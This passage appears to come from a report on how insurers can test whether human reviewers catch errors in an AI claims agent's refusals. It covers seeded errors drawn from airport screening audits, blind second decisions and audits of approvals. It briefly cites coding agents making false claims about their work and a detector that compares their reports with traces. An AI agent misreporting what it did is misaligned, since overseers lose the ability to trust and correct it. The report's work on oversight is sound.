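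The tests need realistic materials and complete records. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A claims reviewer might similarly learn to recognise seeded packages by an old policy number or an unusual file name. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results from the system in the 2013 financial year, partly because the software didn't work with some new X-ray machines and officials had switched the tests off for long periods. An insurer could have the same problem after replacing its agent, when it would most need the results.

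American airports also run separate covert tests, in which people try to carry prohibited items through security. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after the agency worked with local managers to improve the tests. An insurer should therefore be cautious about a high detection rate from a test that the reviewers' own manager ran.

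GAO did not publish the screeners' scores, because some were classified or sensitive and others were unreliable. Its audit shows how such tests can go wrong, but not how much they improve detection. In 2019 GAO reported that government inspectors' covert tests in 2017 had again found deficiencies in screeners' performance, so years of seeded images had not solved the problem.

Pistillo and colleagues cite another precedent in clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They found no comparable test of human reviewers that an AI company had run or made public. They also warn that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers detect in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit for British organisations, goes further than most rules on claims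 review. It suggests, but does not require, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

### Blind second decisions

Seeded errors test only whether a reviewer catches the faults that someone thought of. To find other faults, an insurer can have a second handler decide some of the same claims from the claim file, without seeing the agent's package or the first reviewer's decision. When the two disagree, a third person settles the claim without knowing who made which decision.

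This method can find errors that never appeared on the first reviewer's screen, including the wrong search date if the package contained only a summary. It will miss errors that both handlers would make, such as relying on the same incomplete weather database.

The method takes far more work for each error it finds. In the earlier model, about 4% of approved packages are wrong, so second decisions on 100 packages would turn up about four errors. That result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Finding 30 missed errors would take second decisions on about 750 packages, or almost 190 hours at 15 minutes each. An insurer could make this workload more manageable by concentrating on refusals, where each error matters more, and by spreading the work over several months.

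An insurer can estimate the error rate after review from a sample of approvals. To estimate the detection rate, it also needs the number of errors its reviewers stopped.

### Audits of approvals as well as overrides

The ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reviewer's reasons for it. This record can show where the agent goes wrong and whether reviewers stop sound packages. The errors that reviewers missed are in the packages they approved, so an insurer that audited only overrides would not find them.

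*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies' research, proposes a more useful record. It recommends tracking defects in AI-generated work, including randomly selected outputs, and recording what kind of human review each output received, how much AI assisted the reviewer, how serious each defect was and how long it took to find. An insurer could also record who found each wrong refusal. If nearly all of them come to light through households' complaints, the insurer's own checks are missing them.

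The audit should also lead to corrections. GAO found that the TSA made recommendations after its covert tests but neither required airports to follow them nor tracked whether they did. In the food claim, an auditor who found the wrong date would need to confirm that the agent now uses the date of loss and that the insurer has reopened the other refused claims.

### Which steps researchers have tested

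No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on claims reviewers. The individual steps have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Step | Nearest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the grounds for refusal before seeing the recommendation | Experiments in which people answered first | Reasoned, because the list itself is untested |
| Taking findings to their sources | Experiments with law students and users of web agents | Tested outside claims, with mixed results |
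| Yang and colleagues' four questions | Analysis of false claims by coding agents | Effect on reviewers untested |
| Comparing reports with traces automatically | The detector for coding agents' reports | Tested on software work only |
| Giving refusals most of the time | Expert interviews and arithmetic | Reasoned |
| Seeding errors | Airport screening and laboratory searches | Used and studied outside claims |
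| Blind second decisions and audits of approvals | Proposals from chart audits and AI research | Reasoned |

Other fields have the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it identifies is a test in which ten expert reviewers judged deceptive threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones.

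An insurer could test the procedure by randomly assigning the refusals its reviewers check to either the usual review or the step-by-step one, with the same kinds of seeded error in both groups. If the usual review caught 50% of the errors and the step-by-step review caught 70%, the test would need about 93 seeded errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would need more if a few reviewers handled most of the packages, because each reviewer's results tend to be alike.
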